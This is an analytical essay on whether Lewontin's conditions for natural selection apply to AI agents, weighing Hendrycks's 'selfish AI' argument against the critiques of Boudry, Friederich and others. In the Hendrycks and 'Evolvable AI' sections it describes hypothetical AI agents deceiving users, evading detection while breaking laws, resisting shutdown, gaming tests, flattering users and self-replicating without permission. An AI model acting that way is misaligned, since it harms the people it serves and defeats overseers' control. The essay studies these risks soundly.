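# Lewontin's conditions for natural selection applied to AI agents

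## Lewontin's three conditions and what they guarantee

According to the biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), evolution by natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, the variants leave different numbers of successors, and successors resemble their predecessors. These conditions don't require genes or life, so software might meet them. In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI agents will meet them, and that competition will therefore favour selfish agents.

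Lewontin's three conditions guarantee less than their usual wording suggests. Biologists and philosophers of biology have spent more than fifty years working out how much the conditions do guarantee.

### The 1970 version

Lewontin was reviewing the debate over whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or whole groups. He began by reducing Darwin's argument to three principles.

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour. (Biologists call such observable characteristics the phenotype.)
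2. Different phenotypes survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments. This is differential fitness.
3. There is a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to future generations. Fitness, in other words, is heritable.

Lewontin wrote that a population will undergo evolutionary change while these three conditions hold. "Fitness" means how many successors an individual leaves relative to others, not its health or quality. A sickly plant with a thousand surviving seedlings is fitter than a healthy one with ten.

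The principles leave open how traits are inherited and what kind of thing evolves. Inheritance requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, which Lewontin said could come from Mendelian genes, material in the cell outside the nucleus, or culture. He also held that anything in nature that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences may evolve, from molecules to ecosystems.

The conditions also don't require scarcity. Darwin came to natural selection through Malthus' essay on overpopulation, and his phrase "struggle for existence" suggests rivals fighting over too little food. Lewontin thought such competition was inessential. His example was two strains of bacteria with different division times, growing in more broth than they can use. Suppose one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After three hours, a single cell of the faster strain has 512 descendants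 and a single cell of the slower has 64, so a population that began with equal numbers of each is now eight-ninths the faster strain, even though neither strain has deprived the other of anything.

### Selection at several levels at once

If the principles apply to anything that reproduces with variation, they can apply to a thing and its parts at the same time, and selection can favour different variants at each level. One of Lewontin's examples is a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* known as red, which carries an abnormal particle in its cytoplasm. Crossing the mutant with the normal strain gives a fungus with both kinds of particle. The abnormal particles multiply inside it and suppress the normal ones, but a fungus left with only abnormal particles dies. Selection among particles favours the abnormal type, while selection among whole fungi favours the normal type, and the mixture persists.

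House mice have a gene, called *t*, that is subject to selection at three levels. A male with one copy passes it to about 85% of his effective sperm, instead of the expected half. Males with two copies are sterile. Because mice live in small groups dominated by one or two males, sometimes all the males in a group are sterile, and the group dies out along with its *t* genes.

Lewontin thought that selection at the lower level usually prevails, because selection works faster on units that die and reproduce often and that pass on their characteristics intact, and populations do neither well. A group of cooperators is also unstable, since one selfish mutant or immigrant is enough to start rapid evolution towards selfishness. He complained that biology had a great deal of theory about selection above the level of the individual and almost no direct evidence.

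Evidence for selection among groups has improved. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) cites laboratory, field and breeding experiments in which such selection produced evolutionary change very effectively. The dispute continues, partly because people use one name for four questions: which entity selection acts on directly, which one gets copied, which one acquires adaptations and which one benefits. Measuring differences in success between groups does not settle it either, because those differences may be a by-product of selection at a lower level. Okasha and Otsuka point out in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that a herd of fast deer will do better than a herd of slow deer even if speed helps each deer only as an individual.

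### The trait has to be heritable, and fitness does not

Lewontin soon changed his third principle, and a case from Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) shows why he had to. Suppose that in one generation tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and that height passes from parent to child. In the next generation, height makes no difference and everyone has the same number of offspring. The population has grown taller even though fitness was not heritable, as the children of prolific parents had no more offspring than anyone else.

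From 1978 on, Lewontin's wording requires the variation itself to be heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets the old and new versions side by side. By 1985 he was calling the three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient", in a passage that Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes. From here on, "Lewontin's conditions" refers to the version from 1978 on.

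Godfrey-Smith stresses that heredity requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than individuals drawn at random from the two generations. It sets no fixed standard of copying accuracy, so a degree of resemblance that is ample in one population may be too little in another.

### A population that meets the conditions and stays the same

"Necessary as well as sufficient" is a strong claim, and it fails in both directions. The clearest way to see this is through an equation that the theorist George Price published in 1970:

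change in mean Z = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Z is any trait that can be given a number, such as height. The change in mean Z is the average among the offspring minus the average among the parents. Relative fitness, w, is a parent's number of offspring divided by the average number per parent. Cov(w, Z) is the covariance of fitness and trait across the parents: the average of w × Z minus the product of the averages of w and Z. It is positive if parents with high Z tend to have more offspring, negative if they tend to have fewer, and zero if there is no overall tendency. For each parent, ΔZ is the average Z of its offspring minus its own Z. E_w is the average of those differences over all parents, weighted by w, so a parent with four offspring counts twice as much as a parent with two, and a parent with none does not count.

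The covariance term therefore measures the effect of unequal reproduction, and the other term measures the effect of imperfect inheritance. Lewontin's conditions do not account for these effects acting in opposite directions.

The philosopher Robert Brandon built an example in which they do, with wealth as the trait. Godfrey-Smith prints this version, which groups the twelve parents in pairs. Each individual has only one parent.

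| Parents | Wealth of each (Z) | Offspring of each | Average wealth of those offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 7 and 8 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 9 and 10 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 11 and 12 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 (had there been any) |

Wealth varies among the parents, with four at 2, four at 1.67 and four at 1.33. The four richest have six children between them and the four poorest have two. Heritability, measured as the slope of the line that best predicts offspring wealth from parental wealth, is high at 0.74 (or 0.75 if 1.67 and 1.33 stand for exact thirds). All three conditions hold, yet the children's generation has exactly the same distribution of wealth.

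The Price equation shows why mean wealth did not change despite selection. The average number of offspring is one, so each parent's w is its number of children. The parents' mean wealth is 5/3, but it rises to 16/9 when each parent is counted once per child. The difference, +1/9, is Cov(w, Z), the contribution of selection. However, four of the twelve children, those of parents 3, 4, 7 and 8, are each a third of a unit poorer than their parent, which changes the mean across all twelve by −1/9. The two effects sum to zero. Heritability did not reveal the loss because it is a slope, which measures how closely differences among offspring follow differences among parents. Those differences can match closely even when the offspring are poorer on average.

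If those four children had lost a little more, mean wealth would have fallen even though the rich have the most children. The argument therefore doesn't depend on exact cancellation, which is fair to call contrived and which Godfrey-Smith concedes might count as special.

He also gives cases that don't depend on a downward shift across the whole population. In one, a single tall parent has seven children, three of them short, while every other parent has one child exactly like itself. Height is heritable across the population, but the parent with the most children transmits it poorly, so the average height does not change. In another case, from textbook genetics, individuals of intermediate height carry one copy each of two gene variants and leave the most offspring. Tall parents tend to have tall children and short parents short ones, yet each generation has the same mix as the last.

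Populations can also evolve without meeting the conditions. Suppose there are two types that each split into two, one daily and the other every two days. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, so offspring number does not vary as the later wording requires, but the faster type still takes over. Lewontin's own bacteria are an example. His 1970 principles handle this case better than the later wording does because they refer to "rates". Earnshaw-Whyte (2012) goes further in *Increasingly Radical Claims about Heredity and Fitness* and argues that selection does not require heredity at all.

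Godfrey-Smith concludes that people have used one short formula both as a recipe for predicting change from a few ingredients and as a summary of every case. Such a recipe will miss some cases, and a summary that covers them all will not predict much. As a recipe, the three conditions are an approximation. Bourrat (2015), in *How to Read ‘Heritability’ in the Recipe Approach to Natural Selection*, replies that the conflict between the recipe and the equations is superficial and comes from defining heritability loosely. The obvious repair is to weight each parent by its number of offspring when calculating heritability. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is reasonable, but it makes heritability depend on fitness, so one can no longer check the recipe's ingredients separately.

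The Price equation cannot replace the recipe as a way to predict evolutionary change either. Okasha and Otsuka emphasise that it is an identity, true of any population, whose right-hand side redescribes a change that has already happened. Nobody can fill in its terms before seeing the offspring. To predict the next generation, one must also make assumptions about what causes what, and assume that those causes will stay the same.

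### Accident, association and choice

Lewontin's later wording also includes more ordinary cases in which a trait spreads without causing its bearers to leave more offspring. Individuals with the trait may leave more offspring by luck, which biologists call drift. Or the trait may do nothing itself but spread because it occurs in individuals who also have a useful one, which they call hitchhiking. Both cases fit the wording because the trait varies, its bearers leave more offspring and the offspring inherit it.

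Godfrey-Smith excludes them by adding a causal requirement. For a trait to evolve by natural selection, differences in that trait must be part of the reason for the differences in reproduction. He summarises evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to variation in its members' characteristics, where the variation causes different rates of reproduction and is inherited by offspring. The philosopher Samir Okasha had hoped for something more quantitative, using probabilities to separate the share of a change due to selection from the share due to chance. Godfrey-Smith objects that an organism can have exactly the expected number of offspring by accident. The causal test looks crude beside the mathematics, but it addresses the right question. It also means that watching a trait spread is not enough to show that selection favoured it.

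In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Jeler argues against philosophers who treat fitness itself, understood as an overall ability to survive and reproduce, as the cause of selection. He uses an example from Elliott Sober in which one type of animal is more prone to disease and another to predators, but both have the same overall chance of surviving. The fitness-centred view implies that no selection is happening. Yet disease is steadily removing one type and predators the other, and it seems odd to deny that this is selection just because their overall chances of surviving are equal.

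Godfrey-Smith rejects two further restrictions that people often read into Darwinism. He holds that variation need not be random. Selection can work on variants that already lean in some direction, even a useful one, although it then explains less of the result. He also draws no line between natural selection and artificial selection, in which people choose which individuals breed. Preference and choice play a key part in many cases that everyone calls natural, whether or not humans are involved, and he holds that the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology. A pigeon breeder's flock meets Lewontin's conditions as well as a wild flock does. In his textbook chapter, he adds that processes which meet the conditions can still differ in how Darwinian they are.

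### Which trait, in which direction, how fast

Lewontin drew on the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's mean fitness changes at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. The theorem does not hold in several realistic settings, such as when a type's fitness depends on how common it is, but Lewontin kept its qualitative conclusion that variation in fitness limits the rate of evolution. If all variants do about equally well, selection changes the population little, however much the variants differ in other ways. The rate also depends on how faithfully units transmit their differences and how quickly generations turn over.

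Which trait spreads depends on the environment. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules that copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. Copying errors produced a variant that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, so the variant took over. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so resistance gave the variant no advantage.

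The trait that spreads need not be new or impressive. When dark peppered moths became common in industrial regions, selection had only changed the proportions of existing types, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, whereas the beaks of Darwin's finches went beyond anything in the ancestral population. The trait also need not benefit the population. In Lewontin's example, selection among individuals favours each improvement in how efficiently a herbivore gathers food, and at the extreme the animals exhaust their food and go extinct.

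Selection does not always favor the harsher variant either. Australia brought in the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Over the following years it killed fewer, partly because the rabbits had become more resistant. But when researchers gave virus from the wild to laboratory rabbits, they found that the virus had also grown milder. Mildness gave a virus no advantage over other viruses inside the same rabbit. Lewontin argued that milder strains spread better between rabbits because mosquitoes carry the virus and do not bite dead rabbits, so a strain that killed its host quickly had less time to spread. Rabbit fleas can carry the virus away from a corpse, so he predicted that bringing them to Australia, which people were then trying to do, would stop the virus from becoming milder.

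## The argument that selection will favour selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may come to dominate AI development because competition weakens the measures people take to keep AI safe. Nobody knows how future AI agents will work, but Hendrycks holds that we can still predict something about their character, just as Darwin could form the theory of evolution long before anyone knew about DNA.

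The argument makes fewer assumptions than many other arguments that AI could be dangerous. Hendrycks describes earlier accounts as often relying on a flaw in training that gave one powerful system a bad goal. His argument does not require such a flaw, malicious intent or a single dominant system. He allows that some developers will succeed in building altruistic agents, but he expects others to build less altruistic agents that outcompete the altruistic ones.

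He illustrates this with a story he calls speculative. Companies give their agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. That agent has more options, so it does better whenever undetected lawbreaking helps, and rivals copy it. Meanwhile, after months in which no agent needs correcting, companies drop their checks to save money. Agents take over spending, hiring and eventually the design of new agents, so people have less say in what the next generation is like.

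### How AI agents would meet the conditions

Hendrycks expects variation because he expects many AI agents. Armies, companies and individuals want different things and will adapt agents to their own purposes. Groups of different AI systems also tend to be more accurate than a single system.

He calls heritability "retention" and describes several ways it can happen. Developers can copy an agent, modify an earlier version as Google does with its Chrome browser, or train a new agent to imitate an old one. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

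Differential fitness requires only that some agents spread more than others. An agent can spread by being useful or just by seeming useful. People reward answers they believe to be right, so a model can do well by telling them what they want to hear. An agent also lasts longer if its owner cannot easily switch it off, perhaps because their daily business depends on it.

Meeting the conditions does not make something dangerous, and Hendrycks does not claim that it does. He lists car designs, languages, musical genres and political parties as other things that meet them. He worries more about AI agents because they can act for themselves, may one day persist without people, and could compete with people directly.

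### What "selfish" means here

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner, and genes for this behaviour spread without any lion intending it. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless has often behaved selfishly in the same sense, even if it has no concept of a human, and so has a technology that addicts its users.

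On this view, the information matters rather than the individual. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because the relatives she protects share her genes. For the same reason, Hendrycks often describes AIs as selfish if they are altruistic towards other AIs but not towards humans.

Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfishness, but makes the conclusion less alarming. An honest, patient AI tutor might spread because students learn well from it, while human tutors lose work. The tutor would count as selfish because the information behind its patience would propagate at others' expense, even though it deceived nobody. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that selfishness doesn't entail seeking power or preserving oneself, since either can reduce fitness. An agent that hoards resources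 may be less fit than one that gives some up to create others like itself.

The argument therefore also needs the claim that deceiving people or escaping their control will help AI agents spread. That depends on the environment, and Hendrycks takes competition to be its main feature.

### Competition and the loss of transparency

Hendrycks draws his historical evidence from the move to deep learning. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through about 200 million moves a second. It followed explicit rules that people could inspect, and its components had known functions. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. It played better than Deep Blue and could learn other games, but its designers could not directly see how it chose its moves. Large language models continued the trend. They learned from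 text and acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor foreseen. At each step, Hendrycks argues, developers gained performance and lost some transparency and control.

This shows that an industry can give up a valuable safety property without anyone wanting to lose it. Developers chose versatility and got opacity along with it, much as a useless trait can spread because it is linked to a useful one. But opaque systems are not necessarily selfish; AlphaZero doesn't mislead its operators or resist shutdown. The history is therefore much stronger evidence that competition erodes safety than that it produces selfish agents.

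### Why cooperation would not protect people

Natural selection has also produced much cooperation. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for members of their group that have failed to feed. Hendrycks thinks that most of the mechanisms behind such behaviour would not make AIs kind to people.

Reciprocity can make even selfish individuals cooperate when they meet repeatedly and can repay favours, or when a good reputation brings help from others. But it lasts only while each side has something to offer, and Hendrycks expects that highly capable AIs would eventually gain little from people. He points out that humans rarely cooperate with ravens. His argument is compatible with reciprocity while AIs still depend on human work and resources.

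Kin selection favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. According to a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours an altruistic act when

r × b > c

The cost to the individual who helps is c, and the benefit to the recipient is b, both measured in offspring. Relatedness, r, is one half for full siblings, so selection favours giving up one offspring to help a sibling only if the sibling gains more than two. Hendrycks reverses the inequality, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness. It must be smaller, and his version, taken literally, would make altruism easiest between unrelated individuals.

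Hamilton's rule, stated correctly, supports his conclusion. AIs and humans share so little of the relevant information that their relatedness, r, is close to zero, and hardly any benefit to humans would be large enough for selection to favour an AI's sacrifice. Between two exact copies, r is one, so selection would favour any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. Kin selection would therefore tend to make AIs favour one another.

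Selection between groups has a similar drawback. A group of cooperators may outcompete a group of cheats, but Hendrycks argues that a group of only AIs would outcompete a group of AIs and humans unless the humans contributed something. Groups whose members cooperate can also be hostile to other groups. Chimpanzees, for example, often help members of their own troop and viciously attack other troops.

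He is also unwilling to rely on AIs becoming moral as they become more intelligent. That would require moral truths that reason can discover, that are good for humans, and that AIs choose to act on. For instance, an AI could conclude that it ought to maximise pleasure and that digital minds produce pleasure more efficiently than people.

### How strong the pressure would be

Hendrycks thinks that the basic conditions guarantee evolution by natural selection, so only its intensity is in question. That is too strong, since a population can meet Lewontin's conditions and stay the same. But intensity does matter, and he gives three things that would increase it: rapid adaptation, many varied AIs, and intense economic or international competition. He supports the second with Fisher's theorem, which concerns variation in fitness, so differences between agents would intensify selection only if they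 affected how often people copy an agent.

He proposes that developers train agents on objectives that balance different moral views, add an "artificial conscience" that blocks harmful actions, and inspect the inner workings of networks for signs of deception. He also suggests that AIs could cooperate against rogue ones and that governments could regulate development. He thinks none of these remedies is sufficient alone, partly because an agent that can tell when it is being tested could behave well until the test is over. He also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, and urges companies and countries to cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures".

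### Any resemblance, or resemblance without bias

In the main text, Hendrycks says that AIs satisfy retention if each generation copies, learns from or is influenced by earlier ones "in any way". In the appendix, he follows Godfrey-Smith and restates the conditions more carefully. In this version, a trait must be part of the reason its bearers leave more information behind, and variation must be "retained without developmental bias".

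He does not define that phrase. Read alongside the Price equation, it rules out systematic differences between predecessors and successors. Such differences could cancel the effect of selection, and AI developers introduce them deliberately.

Suppose half of all agents are deceptive, and each deceptive agent leaves three copies while each honest one leaves one. Deceptive agents would then make up three-quarters of the next generation. But if developers retrain all the copies before releasing them, and this removes the deception from a third of the deceptive ones, the deceptive share falls back to half. Deception does not spread, even though the condition in the main text holds. Successors still resemble their predecessors, since two-thirds of the deceptive agents' copies are deceptive and none of the honest agents' copies are.

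Bias can also push in the other direction. If training rewards pleasing answers, each version may flatter its users more than the last, even if every version spreads equally well. To separate this kind of change from selection, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included a comparison group in which they copied agents regardless of success.

"In any way" is also too loose because, if all companies train on much the same text, a new model may resemble its rivals' models as closely as its own predecessor. Such shared resemblance is not heredity, and it does not allow selection to make some traits more common than others.

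### Agents, models and designs

Lewontin's conditions must hold for a single population, but Hendrycks takes his examples from several. In his examples, an agent that resists shutdown is a running program, a company that improves on last year's version modifies a model (the trained network on which many agents may run), and the change from Deep Blue to deep learning was a change of design.

A million agents running on one unchanged model have identical trained parameters, so they can pass on differences only in things such as their prompts, memories and tools. An agent that makes itself hard to switch off will keep running, but it leaves no successors unless someone or something copies it. Hendrycks also suggests that several AI generations could pass within minutes. That is plausible for agents that rewrite their own code, but not for models that take weeks or months to train.

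Selection could favour different traits at different levels, as it does with the *t* gene in mice. An agent that hoards computing time might outlast the agents around it but lead customers to abandon the model it runs on.

Hendrycks could reply that the agents compete while the information spreads. *Evolutionary Pressures*, in his textbook the AI Safety Book (2024), takes this approach and treats information as the level of selection relevant to AI. But the information could be a model's parameters, a prompt, a dataset or an idea for an architecture, and each varies and spreads differently, so a test of the argument has to specify one. Pilgrim and colleagues chose the system prompt, the standing instructions that each agent inherited in altered form. They ran all their agents on the same model so that the agents differed only in this prompt.

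### Selection without competition

Hendrycks writes that natural selection depends on competition, and that unprecedented global coordination could therefore thwart it. Lewontin's conditions do not require competition. In his example, bacteria that divide faster take over even when the broth is unlimited.

If governments ended the race between AI companies by licensing a single developer, its customers would still adapt their agents and copy some versions more than others, so selection would continue. It would favour different agents, though, because the developer would have more time for testing and less reason to reward agents that cut corners. The proposed cooperation could therefore still reduce the danger, but people would need to keep watching which agents spread afterwards.

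### Later versions of the argument

Hendrycks has restated the argument several times without changing its conclusion. He presented it to a general audience in TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023). In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) set out the same two premises and added that natural selection makes some misalignment inevitable. The textbook words the conditions more exactly. Later generations must retain some of the traits that vary, rather than just resemble earlier ones in some way, and those differences must cause unequal propagation. The textbook still holds that selection will favour selfish AI by default.

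### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels developed the evolutionary case further in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. A major transition is a change in the units that evolve, such as the origin of multicellular organisms from single cells. The abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve.

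The paper distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment without that control. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a critical response by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, describes the paper's example of Tierra, a digital world in which programs copied themselves, competed for memory and processing time, and evolved into parasites. On Boudry's reading, the three authors, unlike Hendrycks, don't claim that uncontrolled evolution is already under way, but they think AI research is moving dangerously close to it.

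They also think the danger could arrive well before AI matches human intelligence. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute (the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), they point out that the rabies virus manipulates its mammalian hosts with no intelligence at all. To cause harm, an efficient self-replicating system would only need to use resources that people also need.

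AI could also evolve faster than organisms. Animals generally cannot genetically pass on what they learn, but an AI system could save an improvement it made during use and pass it to every copy. It could also exchange components with other systems. In an article that Stuff reprinted, the biologist Rob Brooks explains the paper's comparison with horizontal gene transfer, in which organisms acquire genes from organisms other than their parents. A language model might work out what it needed to survive and replicate, then find the code for it and add that code to itself.

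If agents can change their own code and exchange code with each other, the danger is greater but the Darwinian explanation is weaker. When an agent deliberately adds code that helps it survive, its own planning explains the new trait, and selection explains at most how widely the trait then spreads. Exchange also makes it harder to say what is evolving, because a piece of code that passes between many unrelated agents has its own lineage and could spread even if it harmed the agents carrying it.

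According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the paper's main recommendation is "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction. The reason given is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This is a real risk, but variants will escape only if some can already evade control, or become able to before people wipe out the population. Smallpox, for example, was eradicated even though vaccination never reached everyone.

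Complete control would also be hard in the world the authors describe. In a passage Boudry quotes, they stress that anyone can cheaply copy and modify open-weights models, whose trained parameters are free to download, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions succeed. A central authority could restrict future releases but could not easily recall the copies people already have.

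Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding is not safe either, because breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also see a trade-off between making AI useful and keeping it controllable. An AI that deceived people could gain leverage over them and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. The breeder scenario would then become an ecosystem scenario. As evidence that this could happen, Müller and colleagues cite reports of AI systems copying themselves without permission, though they accept that this behaviour did not evolve.

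The boundary between the two scenarios is not obvious. With open-weights models, for example, people may choose each copy and modification, as breeders do, while nobody controls the population as a whole. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can act on the distinction, and should assess the whole system around a model as well as the model itself.

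## The objection that humans choose which AI systems are copied

The difference between breeding and uncontrolled evolution also matters for Hendrycks' argument, because the lions and chimpanzees he cites evolved without breeders. Boudry and Friederich base their objection on this difference in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*. They grant that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that this makes selfish AI likely while people decide which systems get copied.

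### Two meanings of "natural selection"

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two senses of "natural selection". He shows that AI development counts as natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense. He then says that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, which is true mainly of blind selection, where no foresighted agent chooses which individuals get copied. In the wild, staying alive and gathering resources help almost any organism leave more offspring, so selection has repeatedly favoured both. But Lewontin's conditions also hold when a breeder chooses which individuals reproduce, and then the result depends on what the breeder wants.

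Dogs are the main example of selection by humans. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies inherit some of their parents' temperament, and when a dog attacks a human, people kill it or stop it from breeding. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold, and many breeds have become meek and obedient. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs used the same method to produce aggressive ones.

Hendrycks deliberately left out the distinction between natural and artificial selection, citing Godfrey-Smith's dismissal of it. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but it greatly affects which traits spread.

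This objection defeats any direct inference from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness, because the conditions don't specify which trait will spread. But Hendrycks's case also rests on how competition affects the people who build AI. Dogs are weak evidence about that, because few breeders have been under military pressure to produce more ruthless dogs than a rival country.

### How Darwinian AI development is

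In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed comparing evolving populations by placing them in what he called Darwinian spaces. Each dimension is one way a population can be more or less like the textbook case. One is how faithfully parents transmit their traits, and another is how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics instead of luck. A third is the smoothness of the fitness landscape. In a smooth landscape, small changes in design usually make small changes in fitness. Boudry and Friederich's examples of marginal cases include empires, which grow and displace one another without having offspring, and most computer viruses, which spread at different rates but don't mutate.

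AI development differs from textbook natural selection. Animals inherit mostly from their parents, so their family tree branches cleanly, but AI companies borrow from rivals, so AI lineages also merge. Organisms mostly change in small steps, while engineers can replace a whole design at once because they have some idea of what the new one will do. It is also unclear whether most variation in AI would come from copying errors, as in DNA, or from changes that designers make deliberately. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't settle this.

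Most of these differences offer people little protection. Bacteria often swap genes across lineages, which has helped antibiotic resistance spread. If one company found that a manipulative sales agent earned more, its rivals could copy the idea without waiting for their own agents to develop it. A large redesign can also go wrong as easily as a small one.

Boudry and Friederich distinguish foresight about variation, where engineers guess which changes will help, from foresight about selection, where somebody decides which variants to keep. They rightly treat the second as more important. A selector who could recognise dangerous variants and wanted to avoid them could keep them from spreading, even if every variant arose at random.

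### Domesticated animals and "selfish" genes

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Domestication is a matter of degree, and house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. By this test, AI was firmly domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. Some developers use genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary candidate solutions and keep the best, but people still decide whether to launch, change or abandon the results.

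Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could select AI systems for lethality while controlling every copy, much as breeders produced the American Bully XL, a dog that can endanger even its owner.

Boudry and Friederich use cocker spaniels to separate "selfish" genes from selfish individuals. People breed these dogs because they find them cute. One could also say that the dogs' genes manipulate people into copying them by producing floppy ears and fluffy fur. That description isn't strictly wrong, but it adds nothing to the plain explanation, and it doesn't make the spaniel selfish. Talk of selfish genes is most useful where nobody is doing the selecting, because then the genes' success explains the design.

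Hendrycks' definition of selfish behaviour is so broad that it also covers a spaniel's ears, so it cannot support the inference that an AI will resist its owners. Boudry and Friederich argue that this inference requires selfishness in a sense closer to the everyday one, where the AI's unconditional goals include its own continued existence, whatever its designers want.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this distinction is misplaced. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a higher content of THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry answers that such cases raise familiar worries about addiction, and that the purposes behind them are human. He is right that the plant has no intentions. But people who select a product for its appeal can still end up with one that harms its users, and an AI could cause harm in this way without being selfish.

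### Choosing under pressure

Hendrycks anticipated this objection in his appendix. He first answers that people nominally in control often have little choice. A company keeps the agents that help it survive in the market, even if its staff think others are safer. If someone selects an AI to make it more competitive, he writes, this "is easily interpreted as natural selection". On that view, nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection.

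Calling developers' choices natural selection because developers compete in a market achieves little by itself. Dog breeders also sell puppies in a market, so their work would count as natural selection too, but their dogs would be just as gentle. The substantive claim is that competition may prevent a developer who wants safe AI from building it, because less careful rivals would go on building fitter agents. Whether this happens depends on what customers, governments and courts reward.

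He also argues that selection can come too late. Once people depend on an agent, removing it becomes difficult, just as nobody can now shut down the internet and start again with a more secure design. This is a stronger answer, because a breeder who stops breeding from a dog that bites loses only one dog, while a hospital that runs its scheduling, billing and records through one AI system may keep the system even after finding a serious fault. People would still decide whether the system is copied, but they would be much less free to decide against it.

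Charles Darwin described unconscious selection, a process between deliberate breeding and blind selection. People keep the animals they value most, with no plan to alter the breed, but the breed changes over generations. According to *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*, a study of Darwin's work, he gave this process a fundamental part in the history of domestication because natural selection would inevitably operate even in a human-made environment.

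Boudry and Friederich mention unconscious selection but make little use of it. It weakens their contrast between blind and guided evolution, because people can choose every copy and still get a trait that nobody wanted. Boudry describes the pressure for helpful and cooperative AI as so strong that it makes systems annoyingly sycophantic. Many customers prefer flattering answers, though few ask for them. Sycophancy is much less serious than power-seeking, but it shows that human selection is safe only to the extent that people notice what they are selecting.

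### Aircraft and reactors

Competition does not always make technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation became much safer while airlines and manufacturers competed for customers. Passengers want to survive, so an airline with a reputation for accidents loses money. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

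Their other case is nuclear power, which now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents, although early critics expected competition between operators to erode safety standards. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter account for general readers, Boudry (2025) attributes this safety record mainly to public fear of radiation, apart from the technology's intrinsic safety. He thinks the rules that resulted from this fear have become excessive.

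Hendrycks also notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years, and he credits regulators who must approve an aircraft's design before it enters service. He quotes the saying that aviation rules "are written in blood", meaning that they came after disasters, and he wants AI rules to come before any disaster.

The two sides therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. These cases refute the idea that competition must erode safety, but they don't show that competition produces safety by itself. Boudry and Friederich say the result also depends on consumer preferences, strict regulation and liability. Airlines had all three. Plane crashes are also public, and investigators can usually trace them to a cause. An AI agent, however, may quietly mislead a company's customers for years before anyone notices, while the company profits. The aviation comparison supports Hendrycks'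 case for regulation at least as well as it supports his critics' case against selfish AI.

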